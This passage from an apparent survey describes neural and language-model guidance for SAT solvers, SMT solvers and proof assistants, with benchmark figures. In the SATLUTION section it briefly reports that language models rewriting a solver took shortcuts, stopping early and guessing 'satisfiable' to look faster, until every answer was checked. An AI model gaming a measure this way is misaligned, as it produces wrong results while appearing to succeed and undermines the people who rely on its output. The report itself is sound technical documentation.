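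The gain on competition problems probably came mostly or entirely from resetting the scores now and then, because Glucose solved just as many when Selsam and Bjørner gave it random scores instead of the network's predictions. MiniSat's results fit this explanation, since 16 of its 18 extra problems were satisfiable and so had no unsat core to predict. But on 303 hard scheduling problems, Glucose solved 20% more with the network and 2.5% fewer with random scores. The training data included easier parts of these same problems, so the network had learned something useful about a familiar kind of formula.

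### SAT-ACT: comparing decisions from the same point

SAT-ACT also runs its network during the search, but at most three or five times per problem. Sun and colleagues designed it to learn from the consequences of individual decisions. The network scores both possible values of every free variable. Unlike NeuroCore's network, it processes the current values of the variables as well as the clauses, so its scores depend on the current state of the search.

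To produce training data, the solver CaDiCaL first works on a formula in the usual way, and the researchers pick up to six points in its search. At each point they choose up to eight variables. These include the one CaDiCaL would have picked, others that score well under two hand-made rules, and some random ones. They then restart CaDiCaL, replay the search up to that point, force one decision and let the solver continue by itself. They repeat this for both values of each variable, which gives up to 16 runs from the same starting point. Each run has a limited budget. Here are four such runs with invented numbers:

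| Forced decision | Finished? | Conflicts | Propagations | Decisions | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true | yes | 12 | 400 | 30 | 0 |
| x false | yes | 15 | 520 | 34 | 0 |
| y true | yes | 10 | 450 | 28 | 0 |
| y false | no | – | – | – | – |

A propagation is a value that follows from earlier choices. SAT-ACT ranks any decision that led to a finished run above one that did not, so "y false" comes last. If both runs finished, it ranks one decision above the other when its run was no worse on any of the four counts and better on at least one. Both "x true" and "y true" therefore rank above "x false". But "x true" needed fewer propagations than "y true" and more conflicts, so SAT-ACT leaves that pair unranked. A third test gives a higher rank to decisions that led almost directly to the answer, for example by reaching a solution with no further guesses. If the tests give conflicting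 rankings for a pair, SAT-ACT leaves it unranked too. In the actual data, between 71% and 79% of pairs received a ranking.

If decision A beats decision B, training lowers this loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when A's score is higher by two. A second part of the training teaches the network to imitate CaDiCaL's own choice, but only where no tested alternative beat it. The runs from alternative decisions, about 5.2 million in the final data, are needed only for training.

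Sun and colleagues tested SAT-ACT on three families of generated formulas with about 120 variables on average. SR formulas are random, while CA and PS formulas imitate structures found in industrial problems. The table shows the change in the total number of conflicts compared with ordinary CaDiCaL. The last column uses the same networks on formulas with 200 to 400 variables (200 to 300 for PS):

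| Family | Up to 3 network runs | Up to 5 network runs | Larger formulas, up to 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | −38.0% | −42.5% | −28.2% |
| CA | −11.1% | −20.9% | −3.7% |
| PS | −33.2% | −43.7% | −3.9% |

These gains are in search steps and do not save time. CaDiCaL often solves the smaller formulas within milliseconds, while five runs of the network take 69 to 101 milliseconds in total. On the larger PS formulas, the median problem still needed only about half as many propagations, but the total across all problems barely fell, so the savings must have been small on the problems that accounted for most of the propagations.

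SAT-ACT saved some time on harder problems. The researchers trained another network on SAT Competition problems from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,200 main problems from 2023 to 2025, allowing three network runs and 5,000 seconds per problem. Guided CaDiCaL solved 773 problems, and the ordinary version solved 768. The guided version solved 21 problems that the ordinary version did not, but missed 16 that the ordinary version solved. This difference could easily be due to chance.

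The running times are better evidence. On the 752 problems that both versions solved, guided CaDiCaL took 10% less time in total, even though each network run added about ten seconds. It was faster on 448 of them and slower on 304. Both versions used the same settings, two of which differed from CaDiCaL's defaults. The test did not include a version with random scores, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the search, as some of NeuroCore's did.

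### Running the network once, before the search

Running the network only once can avoid most of the computational overhead. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) keeps NeuroCore's periodic resets but reuses the same predictions each time. Other systems use the network's output only to set up the solver before it runs.

*NeuroBack* predicts which value the solver should try first for each variable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained its network on backbone variables, which have the same value in every solution of a formula. In a formula with the clauses "v1 or not v2", "v2 or v3" and "v2", v1 and v2 must be true, so they belong to the backbone, while v3 can have either value. A wrong guess for a backbone variable always leads to a conflict eventually. Backbone variables made up 27% of all variables in the training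 data, and the researchers expected what the network learned from them to help with the others too.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a faster solver. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier system correctly predicted the values of 78% of backbone variables but did not make MiniSat faster. NeuroBack helped Kissat, a much stronger solver than MiniSat, solve 5.2% more problems from the 2022 SAT Competition without needing a graphics card.

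RLAF, which *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* introduced in 2025, doesn't need a person to decide what makes a variable important. Its network gives each variable a preferred value and a positive weight w(x). The solver multiplies the weight by its own score and picks the variable with the highest result:

next variable = the x with the largest w(x) · score(x)

The weights stay fixed while the solver's own scores continue to change during the search.

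The training signal is the number of decisions the solver needs. In each of 2,000 training rounds, the system takes 100 formulas and draws 40 random settings for each, which vary around the network's current predictions. It runs the solver with every setting and compares the results for the same formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is minus the number of decisions. If four settings led to 80, 100, 100 and 120 decisions, their advantages would be about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the weights and values of the first setting more likely and those of the last less likely. The system compares results only within a formula because some formulas are much harder than others, whatever the settings. Training each network takes eight million solver runs, so the training formulas must be solvable in a fraction of a second. After training,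 the system uses the most likely setting instead of a random one.

*Learning from Algorithm Feedback* tested RLAF in two solvers. Glucose uses CDCL, while March compares the effects of possible choices before each decision and is particularly strong on random formulas. The researchers trained a separate network for each solver and each kind of problem, then tested it on larger or harder problems of the same kind. The table shows the average time in seconds on the hardest test sets, including the time for the network:

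| Test problems | Glucose | Guided Glucose | March | Guided March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Graph colouring, satisfiable | 25.0 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 18.7 |
| Graph colouring, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

These savings are in real time, and the network took only about 0.1 seconds or less. Guidance clearly failed only with March on unsatisfiable random formulas, where March's own rule is already very strong. The choice of solver can matter more than guidance, since ordinary March solved the satisfiable random formulas about 25 times as fast as guided Glucose. Fewer decisions explain only part of Glucose's gains. On unsatisfiable random formulas, guided Glucose made 6% fewer decisions but took 41% less time, so each decision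 must have led to less work.

The networks for Glucose and March gave similar weights to the same variables, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. This suggests they had learned something about the formulas as well as about the solver. On the colouring and cipher problems, variables with high weights mostly belonged to the unsat core, although nobody had trained the networks to find it. RLAF also beat networks that predicted the core directly.

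RLAF's tests did not include a broad set of industrial problems, where a similar idea failed. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the order in which a solver should first consider the variables. They first checked whether the order matters by forcing CaDiCaL to begin with each of 50 variables in turn. On four industrial formulas, starting with the best variable gave speedups of 1% to 23% over starting with the median one.

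Eriksson and colleagues tried three ways of finding a good variable order for the network to learn. The first ranks variables by how many conflicts they take part in. The second puts each variable first in many runs and ranks the variables by the average work that follows. The third starts with random orders and repeatedly improves the best one. The network could hardly predict the orders from the third method, but on random formulas, training on them worked about as well as training on the others. The researchers suspect the network learned some feature that all three kinds of order share.

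After training on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network reduced the number of propagations on formulas with up to 200 variables, sometimes by more than half. The gain fell quickly on larger formulas. On a mixture of random, combinatorial and pseudo-industrial formulas, the network reduced CaDiCaL's propagations by 10% to 20% on the easier problems, but showed no clear gain on problems that took more than about 100,000 propagations. On problems from the 2024 SAT Competition, it made no significant difference to either CaDiCaL or MiniSat.

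Eriksson and colleagues suggest two explanations, that the solver's own rule may soon overwrite the suggested order and that good orders may be harder to predict for complex formulas. The first fits the weaker results with MiniSat, which stores the order only in its fast-changing conflict scores, whereas CaDiCaL also puts it in a separate queue. But adding the order back at every restart made MiniSat slower, perhaps because this disturbed useful scores. Overwriting also may not be the whole explanation, because NeuroBack's predictions are only starting values too and still helped Kissat on competition problems. RLAF's weights avoid overwriting because they last for the entire search, but its experiments don't show whether this would help on industrial formulas.

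### Choosing instances in cvc5 and iProver

When a problem contains statements about all objects, an SMT solver must also choose which terms to substitute for the variables. The domino problem has the rule that, for every x, if domino x falls, so does f(x). A SAT solver cannot use this rule directly. It needs instances, which are copies of the rule with a particular term in place of x. Substituting a and f(a) gives "not P(a) or P(f(a))" and "not P(f(a)) or P(f(f(a)))". These two instances contradict the facts that the first domino falls and the third does not, so the SAT solver can finish the proof.

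*Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024) describes how cvc5 alternates between two components. The first searches for a solution to the variable-free part of the problem, treating each general rule as a single statement and ignoring its contents. If it finds a solution, the second adds instances of the rules, and the first searches again. Most instances are useless. The simplest method substitutes every available term, so it would also put b, from the irrelevant row of dominoes, into the rule for P.

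*Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5* (2024) adds a learned model that decides which general statements to skip. In the domino problem, it could skip the rule for the irrelevant row, so cvc5 would make no instances of it. The model does not choose the terms, so it could not prevent cvc5 from putting b into the rule for P. This simple choice works with all of cvc5's methods for making instances, since each goes through the general statements one at a time.

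iProver uses a SAT solver to find useful instances. It first replaces every variable with the same constant k, so the domino rule becomes "not P(k) or P(f(k))". The SAT solver can satisfy this clause by making P(k) false. But in the original rule, "not P(k)" stands for "not P(x)", which contradicts the known fact P(a) when x is a. iProver therefore adds the instance "not P(a) or P(f(a))" and runs the SAT solver again.

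There are usually many such clashes. iProver handles them with a loop like Vampire's, so it also depends on good clause selection. *Guiding an Instantiation Prover with Graph Neural Networks* (Chvalovský, Korovin and colleagues, 2023) uses a network to choose the next clause. The network scores clauses in batches of about 1,000, together with the negated conjecture and a sample of up to 512 clauses that iProver has already selected. Its scores can therefore reflect the progress of the search, unlike Vampire's fixed scores.

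With 15 seconds per problem, iProver solved 500 of 2,896 unseen Mizar problems by itself and 1,093 with the network. On 13,370 theorems from newer Mizar articles, more than half of which use new terms, it solved 1,662 by itself and 3,657 with the network. Much of the gain depended on the training data. When the researchers trained only on the clauses that iProver had selected, as the earlier ENIGMA systems did, it solved at most 741 problems. They got better results by training on the batches that iProver had sent for scoring, which included clauses it never selected. However, the unguided results were fairly low because the tests switched off all of iProver's methods except instantiation. The guided version also ran on a server with eight graphics cards.

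### Choosing steps in connection tableaux

Connection provers such as leanCoP work backwards from a goal. In the domino problem, the prover can start with "not P(f(f(a)))" and look for a clause that contains the opposite. With f(a) substituted for x, the rule contains P(f(f(a))), and its other half, "not P(f(a))", becomes a new goal. Using the rule again leaves "not P(a)", which the fact P(a) closes. These steps build a tree called a tableau, and the proof is complete when no goals are open. The prover can also close a goal that contradicts an earlier one on the same branch. At each step it must choose which clause to use, and a bad choice can lead to a dead end.

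rlCoP, from *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), makes these choices with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It explores many possible sequences of steps and returns more often to promising ones, while still giving some attention to those it has rarely tried. rlCoP learns two things to guide this search. The policy estimates how likely each possible step is to lead to a proof, and the value estimates how promising a whole unfinished tableau is. Without a learned value, rlCoP uses the simple formula 0.95^n, where n is the number of open goals, so a tableau with one open goal gets 0.95 and one with ten gets about 0.60.

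As with Vampire, training alternates between searching for proofs and learning from the results. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) uses the same approach in plCoP, a connection prover written in Prolog. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) guided leanCoP with a graph neural network that ignores symbol names. Earlier experiments had used decision trees. Researchers later used the same network design to choose clauses in E and iProver.

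## The case for using language models to improve the prover in advance

The learned guidance described so far requires running a trained model at least once on every new problem. Another approach uses a language model before any problem arrives. The model writes useful lemmas, tactics or program code, which an ordinary prover then uses without a neural network.

Jian Fang, Yingfei Xiong and their colleagues at Peking University argue on practical grounds for using language models to improve the prover in advance. *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* points out that many makers of safety-critical software are small companies that cannot afford to run a large language model, and that their code is often too confidential to send to an outside model. CoqHammer, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language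 Models* adds that a better prover also helps people who do use language models. It may prove theorems that the model cannot, and when it proves one that the model could have proved, it saves the cost of calling the model.

### Storing knowledge as lemmas

The group's first system, Strat2Rocq, rests on the hypothesis that language models combine steps that a formal proof would take one at a time. For example, a model may go straight from a + b + c to c + b + a without separately applying the rules for reordering and regrouping. The researchers treat each such jump as a small piece of proving skill and store it as a lemma.

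The main example concerns monoids. A monoid is a set with an operation "·" that combines two elements. Grouping does not matter, so x · (y · z) = (x · y) · z, but x · y may differ from y · x. A neutral element e satisfies x · e = e · x = x. Powers are defined by x⁰ = e and xⁿ⁺¹ = x · xⁿ. The theorem is that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x for every n. A person would normally use induction, proving the claim for n = 0 and then showing that if it holds for one n, it also holds for the next. CoqHammer cannot do induction, and it fails on this theorem.

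Strat2Rocq solves the problem with a lemma from a different proof:

1. It gives the language model a theorem from a training collection, here x² = x · x, with the relevant definitions and the earlier part of the file. It asks for a step-by-step proof in English. One step of the model's proof simplifies x¹ to x · e.
2. In the same conversation, it asks the model to generalise the steps into lemmas and to write each one in Rocq with a proof. The step about x¹ becomes the lemma x¹ = x.
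3. If Rocq rejects a lemma or its proof, the model has up to eight rounds to repair it.
4. When a new theorem arrives, CoqHammer can use the accepted lemmas like any other known facts. The language model plays no further part.

With the new lemma, CoqHammer can rewrite the theorem as x¹ · xⁿ = xⁿ · x¹. The usual law for adding exponents turns this into x¹⁺ⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹, which is true because 1 + n = n + 1. The law of exponents also needs induction to prove, but it was already among the known theorems. The only thing missing was a lemma that would lead CoqHammer to write x as x¹, which appears nowhere in the original goal.

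The researchers tested Strat2Rocq on 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects, including CompCert, a verified C compiler. They divided the theorems into three equal parts and tested CoqHammer on each part with lemmas mined from the other two. With 20 seconds per theorem, CoqHammer proved 880 theorems by itself and 998 with the lemmas, a gain of 13.4%. It proved 987 with lemmas from a second language model instead, and 1,019 with both sets. Adding lemmas hardly slows CoqHammer down, because it selects a fixed number of facts for each goal, 1,024 in this test.

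About 43% of the gain came from theorems that people had originally proved by induction. Some of the rest came from restating known facts. In one case, CoqHammer's premise selection missed a necessary fact that was already in the library, but selected an equivalent lemma that the model had stated in a different form.

The language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 8,714 proof steps, but these led to only 4,583 lemmas. The researchers found three main reasons for the losses. First, some of the English proofs were wrong. One theorem assumes the false rule "if P implies Q, then not-P implies not-Q" and asks for a contradiction. The model wrote that the rule was valid and refused to prove the theorem. Second, some proofs used a fact without stating it as a lemma. A proof about powers, for example, replaced n + qn with (1 + q)n without stating separately that the two are equal. Third, some lemmas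 were not proved within the eight rounds. Today's models are much stronger, so they would probably lose fewer steps.

A more serious weakness is that the training and test theorems came from the same projects. The lemma x¹ = x is useful for a theorem about powers in a monoid because both use the same definition of a power. If lemmas help only within the project that produced them, a company has to show its own proofs to a language model, which it wanted to avoid.

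### Storing knowledge as tactics

The group's second system, LLM2Ltac (2026), addresses this by mining tactics instead of lemmas. A lemma states one fact, while a tactic can describe a method that works for many kinds of object. LLM2Ltac derives its tactics from human proofs of 11,725 theorems in Rocq's public standard library. The language model explains what each command in a proof does, describes the general strategy in English, and then writes that strategy as a tactic. From a short proof about binary numbers, for example, it produced a tactic that does induction on a number, list or other object, simplifies the result, and tries to finish with basic reasoning about equality. This tactic lets CoqHammer use induction directly.

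Most of the 35,408 tactics that DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed were useless. After up to three attempts at repair, 13,174 compiled. LLM2Ltac then tried each of these at 93,424 places in proofs from another library, and kept the 2,025 that changed the goal in at least 10% of the places but not in every one. It excluded tactics that always apply because they usually just rename something.

To prove a new theorem, the system first runs CoqHammer. If that fails, it finds the 20 standard-library theorems whose wording is most similar to the goal, applies the tactics mined from them, and runs CoqHammer on the goals that result. It can repeat this on any goal that remains open. The researchers tested it on 6,199 theorems from the same four projects as before, and also gave CoqHammer lemmas that they had mined from the standard library with their own version of Strat2Rocq:

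| Project | Theorems | CoqHammer | With mined lemmas | With mined tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 4,840 | 1,022 | 1,072 | 1,276 |
| Coq-Art | 842 | 411 | 379 | 498 |
| VFA | 330 | 80 | 71 | 99 |
| Ext-Lib | 187 | 79 | 73 | 99 |
| Total | 6,199 | 1,592 | 1,595 | 1,972 |

Adding the lemmas brought almost no overall gain and made CoqHammer worse on three of the four projects, perhaps because they displaced more useful facts from its selection. The tactics improved results on every project, for a total gain of 23.9%. Tactics from GPT-5.2 did almost as well, with 1,950 theorems proved. Mining cost about $1,420 with GPT-5.2 and $109 with DeepSeek.

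The comparison favours the tactics because ordinary CoqHammer had a single call of up to 20 seconds, whereas the extended system could make many calls over 600 seconds. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, or from trying induction at all, which a short hand-written script could also do. But the quality of the tactics does matter. When the researchers skipped the test for general usefulness, the system proved only 1,708 theorems with the same time limit.

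There is some evidence that a better prover also helps language models, though the gains are small. The researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code 200 of the theorems. It proved 101 with ordinary CoqHammer and 111 with the extended version, which also reduced its token use by 10.5%. Strat2Rocq's lemmas gave a simpler agent a gain of 4%.

### Letting a language model rewrite the solver

The most natural place to store such knowledge in a SAT solver is its own code. Unlike a neural network, a new line of C++ in the branching rule takes almost no time to run, and people can read it.

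*AutoSAT* (2024) starts from a simple CDCL solver divided into modules and lets the language model rewrite only the heuristics, such as the rules for choosing variables. According to the paper's journal version, the resulting solvers beat MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat the much stronger Kissat and its tuned versions on only four.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoModSAT, which some of the same researchers built and tested on 11 sets of problems. They wrote a new solver with seven replaceable functions, because the code of Kissat and CaDiCaL was too long and tangled for the model to change reliably. For each set of problems, a preliminary search identifies the functions worth changing. The model then writes new versions, and the system keeps those that make the solver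 faster. In one new version, a variable involved in a conflict gains priority in proportion to 1 + 0.1d, where d is the number of guesses currently in force, so a conflict under 20 guesses counts three times as much as one under none. The researchers warn that nobody can explain why the model chose such constants.

They compared AutoModSAT with Kissat and CaDiCaL, each run with its default settings and with settings chosen by a standard tuning program. The tuner and the language model had 50 attempts each. AutoModSAT beat both tuned solvers on eight of the 11 sets. Fifty attempts may be too few to tune many settings, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. On one of the other sets, tuned Kissat won easily, mainly because the tuner had switched off two kinds of preprocessing. AutoModSAT could not do this because its seven functions did not control them. The rewritten solvers' gains carried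 over to new problems of the same kind but not to other kinds.

The method also works on established solvers. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reports an 11% better score for Z3. AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver with heuristics written by language models, won the main sequential track of the 2025 SAT Competition. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (2025), Ding, Luo and colleagues describe how they made it. They used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code, and changed mainly one function in a variant of Kissat.

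Codel, Fazekas and colleagues' *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* reports that AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 problems, against 321 for the runner-up, an ordinary version of Kissat. It solved more satisfiable problems than the runner-up (173 to 163) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (154 to 158). It is unclear from the ranking how much of the lead came from the new code and how much from the variant of Kissat that the team started with.

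NVIDIA's SATLUTION goes further and lets language models edit an entire solver. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes, another wrote them, and the system tested the new solver on the 400 problems from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. The solver improved quickly at first, partly by combining the strengths of the original five. By the end, the models had added more than 10,000 lines of code.

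Rewriting a solver is riskier than adding lemmas or tactics. Rocq's kernel checks every proof that uses a new lemma or tactic, but a mistake in a solver's code can produce a wrong answer. In early trials without fixed rules, the models tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. Of 20 cycles, seven failed and eight produced much worse solvers. SATLUTION therefore checks every solution a solver returns, and checks the proof whenever a solver reports that no solution exists, before it measures speed.

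### Tuning to the test problems

A system that tries many versions of a solver and keeps the fastest will partly select versions that happen to suit the test problems. AutoModSAT runs this risk because six of its 11 sets contain only 20 or 21 problems. SATLUTION's scores on the 2024 problems are also weak evidence of how it performs on other problems, since it used the 2024 problems as feedback throughout.

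SATLUTION's results on the 2025 problems are much better evidence. On the researchers' own machines, its three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems, while AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and the runner-up 331. At least 300 of the problems had not appeared in an earlier competition. But SATLUTION did not enter the 2025 competition, which requires entrants to submit their final code beforehand. If Yu and colleagues chose their three best solvers by their 2025 scores, the lead is somewhat inflated. They also describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but language models had helped to write AE-Kissat-MAB, so the comparison is partly between two ways of using language models. SATLUTION's needed far more editing and computation.

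The 2026 competition did not show whether such solvers still lead. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories, where they cannot win the regular prizes. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the regular winner of the main track combined Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool. This kind of tool looks for interchangeable parts of a problem, such as the colours in graph colouring, and adds clauses so that the solver need not try every equivalent arrangement. SATLUTION's solvers also use symmetry breaking, but it came from a tool that people had written.

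### Adapting to the problem at hand

A language model that does all its work in advance never receives the problem the prover is working on. If a theorem needs a lemma that nobody has mined, the prover cannot get it from the model. LLM2Ltac adapts a little by choosing tactics from similar theorems, but it measures similarity only by wording. Its tactics run outside the provers that CoqHammer calls, so they can change the goal a prover receives, but unlike the network in Vampire, they cannot influence which clause it selects next.

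Stored code can still react to the search if the model writes it that way. AE-Kissat-MAB uses a bandit rule, which switches between strategies according to how well each has recently worked. One of AutoModSAT's functions compares the quality of recently learned clauses with a longer-term average to decide how far back the solver should jump. The rules stay fixed, however, and a solver tuned for one kind of problem may need to be rewritten for another. *DaSAThco* tries to avoid this by preparing several combinations of heuristics and learning to choose among them based on measurable features of each formula.

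## The case for language models that call a prover while writing a formal proof

Unlike stored lemmas and tactics, a language model working on the theorem itself can respond to what the proof turns out to need. Many researchers therefore let the model write the proof in a proof assistant and call a search prover along the way, usually through a hammer. They argue that the model can choose a plan, state intermediate claims and invent constructions that the theorem doesn't mention. The prover can then fill the gaps between the claims, which takes many small, exact steps and the right facts from a large library. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) conclude that this division seems to work better than having the model do both jobs.

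The usual proof that √2 is irrational shows how the work divides. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, give an Isabelle version of this skeleton, in which each "gap" marks a claim without a proof:

1. Suppose that √2 is rational.
2. Then √2 = a/b for some whole numbers a and b, where b is not 0 and the two have no common factor. (gap)
3. So 2 = a²/b². (gap)
4. Also, b² is not 0. (gap)
5. So 2b² = a². (gap)
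6. So a is even. (gap)
7. So a = 2c for some whole number c. (gap)
8. So b² = 2c². (gap)
9. So b is even. (gap)
10. But a and b have no common factor, which is a contradiction. (gap)

In this example, a person wrote the skeleton, and Isabelle's Sledgehammer closed all nine gaps. For line 6, it selected two library facts about even and odd numbers. The skeleton contains all the ideas, which are to argue by contradiction, take the fraction in its lowest terms and consider whether a and b are even.

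The model can also propose induction, which CoqHammer could not do in the monoid example. Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, use the example n + m = m + n for natural numbers. If the model writes "argue by induction on n", CoqHammer proves the two remaining cases, which are 0 + m = m + 0 and the step from n to n + 1.

Lu and colleagues arrived at this division by studying how GPT-3.5 fails. They asked it to prove 579 theorems about distributed systems in Rocq and sorted the 520 errors by type. In half of them, the model had applied a theorem or assumption that did not fit the goal, and in another 15% it had referred to one that did not exist. The model often had the right overall structure, such as an induction on the right variable, but got the details wrong. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so these figures are more useful for understanding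 where the idea came from than for judging what a model needs today.

Early models were particularly weak at finding the right library facts, a task hammers had been designed to do. Isabelle's main archive of proofs contains more than 200,000 theorems, far too many to fit into a prompt. In the Thor project, only 1.9% of the model's proof steps that used library facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps that used none.

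### What happens during a hammer call

A hammer call has five stages, which Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, illustrate with LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. One of their examples is a theorem about greatest common divisors. For whole numbers, it says that gcd(x, y) equals y, apart from a possible minus sign, exactly when y divides x. Half of this theorem is the claim that if gcd(x, y) equals y, then y divides x. LeanHammer proves that half as follows:

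1. **Premise selection.** Lean sends the goal to a server, which ranks the available facts and returns the 32 that seem most useful. The first is that gcd(x, y) divides x.
2. **Translation.** Lean's logic is richer than the languages of most search provers. A program called Lean-auto translates the goal and the top 16 facts into higher-order logic, in which "for all" can also refer to functions and properties.
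3. **Search.** Zipperposition, a search prover for this logic, finds a proof and reports that it used only two of the 16 facts.
4. **Reconstruction.** LeanHammer passes those two facts to Duper, a less powerful prover that runs inside Lean. Duper searches again, which is much easier with two facts than with 16, and produces a proof in Lean's own terms.
5. **Kernel check.** Lean's kernel checks this proof like any other.

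Zipperposition's proof serves only to identify the useful facts, so Lean never has to rely on that proof being correct. Sledgehammer uses its outside provers the same way.

The other half of the theorem shows that LeanHammer can do some planning itself. Zipperposition could not prove this half from the top 16 facts. But LeanHammer also runs Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches through short sequences of proof steps and can apply any of the 32 facts directly. Aesop applied fact 18, that two numbers are equal, again apart from sign, if each divides the other. This left two smaller goals. Zipperposition and Duper proved the first, that y divides gcd(x, y). The second, that gcd(x, y) divides y, is fact 4.

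LeanHammer's premise selector is a neural network, but it has a different place from the networks inside Vampire and E. It determines which facts the prover starts with, and has no influence on the search after that. The network turns the text of the goal into a vector u and the text of each fact into a vector v. It then ranks the facts by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

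The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server can store the vectors for all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so it only has to compute new ones for the goal and for facts from the user's own project. This takes about a second on an ordinary processor.

To train the network, Zhu and colleagues collected about 5.8 million pairs of a goal and a fact used in its proof. Each training batch contains 256 such pairs and three random unused facts for each. For a goal g and a useful fact p, training raises this share:

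share(p) = exp(sim(g, p) / 0.05) / Σ exp(sim(g, q) / 0.05)

The sum covers p and all the facts q in the batch that the proof of g does not use. It leaves out the other facts the proof uses, because training would otherwise push them away from g. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences, so a fact with similarity 0.8 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with similarity 0.7.

The choice of training pairs also matters. Earlier selectors for Lean learned to predict the facts that the next tactic mentions, since they were meant to help a model write that tactic. A hammer has to finish the whole goal, so Zhu and colleagues included every fact used in the complete proof, even those a tactic used without naming. Their largest network, with 82 million weights, ranked 73% of the necessary facts in its top 32. ReProver, an earlier network with 218 million weights, ranked 39% in its top 32 after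 they retrained it on the same library.

This table shows the share of theorems that LeanHammer proved with different sets of facts:

| Facts supplied | Mathlib (500 test theorems) | Six other Lean projects (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Chosen by the network | 30.1% | 20.7% |
| Taken from the human proof | 41.0% | 26.1% |

When the researchers counted a theorem as proved if any of four versions of LeanHammer succeeded, the share of Mathlib theorems proved rose to 33.3% with facts chosen by the network and 43.0% with the facts from the human proof.

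The network was trained only on Mathlib, but it seems to have chosen facts about as well in the other projects. LeanHammer proved 79% as many theorems in those projects with the network's choices as with facts chosen by humans, compared with 73% on Mathlib. The lower totals in the other projects must come mostly from harder theorems or from other parts of the hammer. The 20.7% figure is probably an underestimate, because a software error made LeanHammer fail on every theorem in one of the six projects when it used the network.

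Even perfect premise selection would leave most of these theorems unproved. Nearly all the ones LeanHammer proved have human proofs of one or two lines. This is a serious limitation if the tool works alone, but much less so if it fills gaps in a proof that a model has already planned.

### Replaying Vampire's proof in Lean

*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) presents Vampire-Hammer, a tool that connects Lean to Vampire. Like LeanHammer, it uses Lean-auto for translation, but it replays Vampire's own proof one step at a time, whereas LeanHammer discards the outside prover's reasoning and has Duper find a new proof.

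Bodingbauer and Kovács extended Vampire to record the details Lean needs for this. In the domino example from the first section, Vampire might derive P(f(a)) from P(a) and "not P(x) or P(f(x))". It would record that a replaced x and which part of the second clause cancelled out. With these details, Lean can usually prove the step without a search, by applying a ready-made theorem about that kind of inference. Vampire-Hammer turns every step into a small lemma, joins the lemmas into one proof and gives it to the kernel.

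The gaps that such a tool closes are not always obvious to a person. One example concerns groups, in which elements can be multiplied and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹. Suppose that the square of every element commutes with everything, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. The claim is that a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ also commutes with everything, for any a and b. The human proof depends on a trick, which is to write this expression as a product of three squares:

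a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ = (a)² · (a⁻¹·b)² · (b⁻¹)²

Vampire-Hammer proves the theorem in one call, without a hint about the squares. So a model can sometimes leave out a clever step as well as a routine one, if the prover can find it with a short search.

Bodingbauer and Kovács tested Vampire-Hammer on 196,083 Mathlib theorems, with ten seconds for each, and it proved 96,289 (49%). They gave the same theorems to five other tools, including Duper, Aesop and Lean's own tactic *grind*. Vampire-Hammer proved 21,158 theorems that none of the others could, which raised the combined total by 20%.

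Every tool received the facts from the original human proof, so the 49% result does not measure what a user could expect on a new theorem. Choosing those facts is the first and often hardest stage of a hammer call. The tools could also use rules that Mathlib makes available everywhere, and in some cases an earlier theorem already provided an equivalent result. The most comparable figure for LeanHammer is 43.0%, which it reached with facts from the human proofs, though the time limits and test theorems differ. Vampire-Hammer does not yet choose facts from the library by itself. Bodingbauer and Kovács suggest adding a selector like LeanHammer's, and a language model could also name the facts in its call.

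### Hammer calls as proof steps, and sketches with gaps

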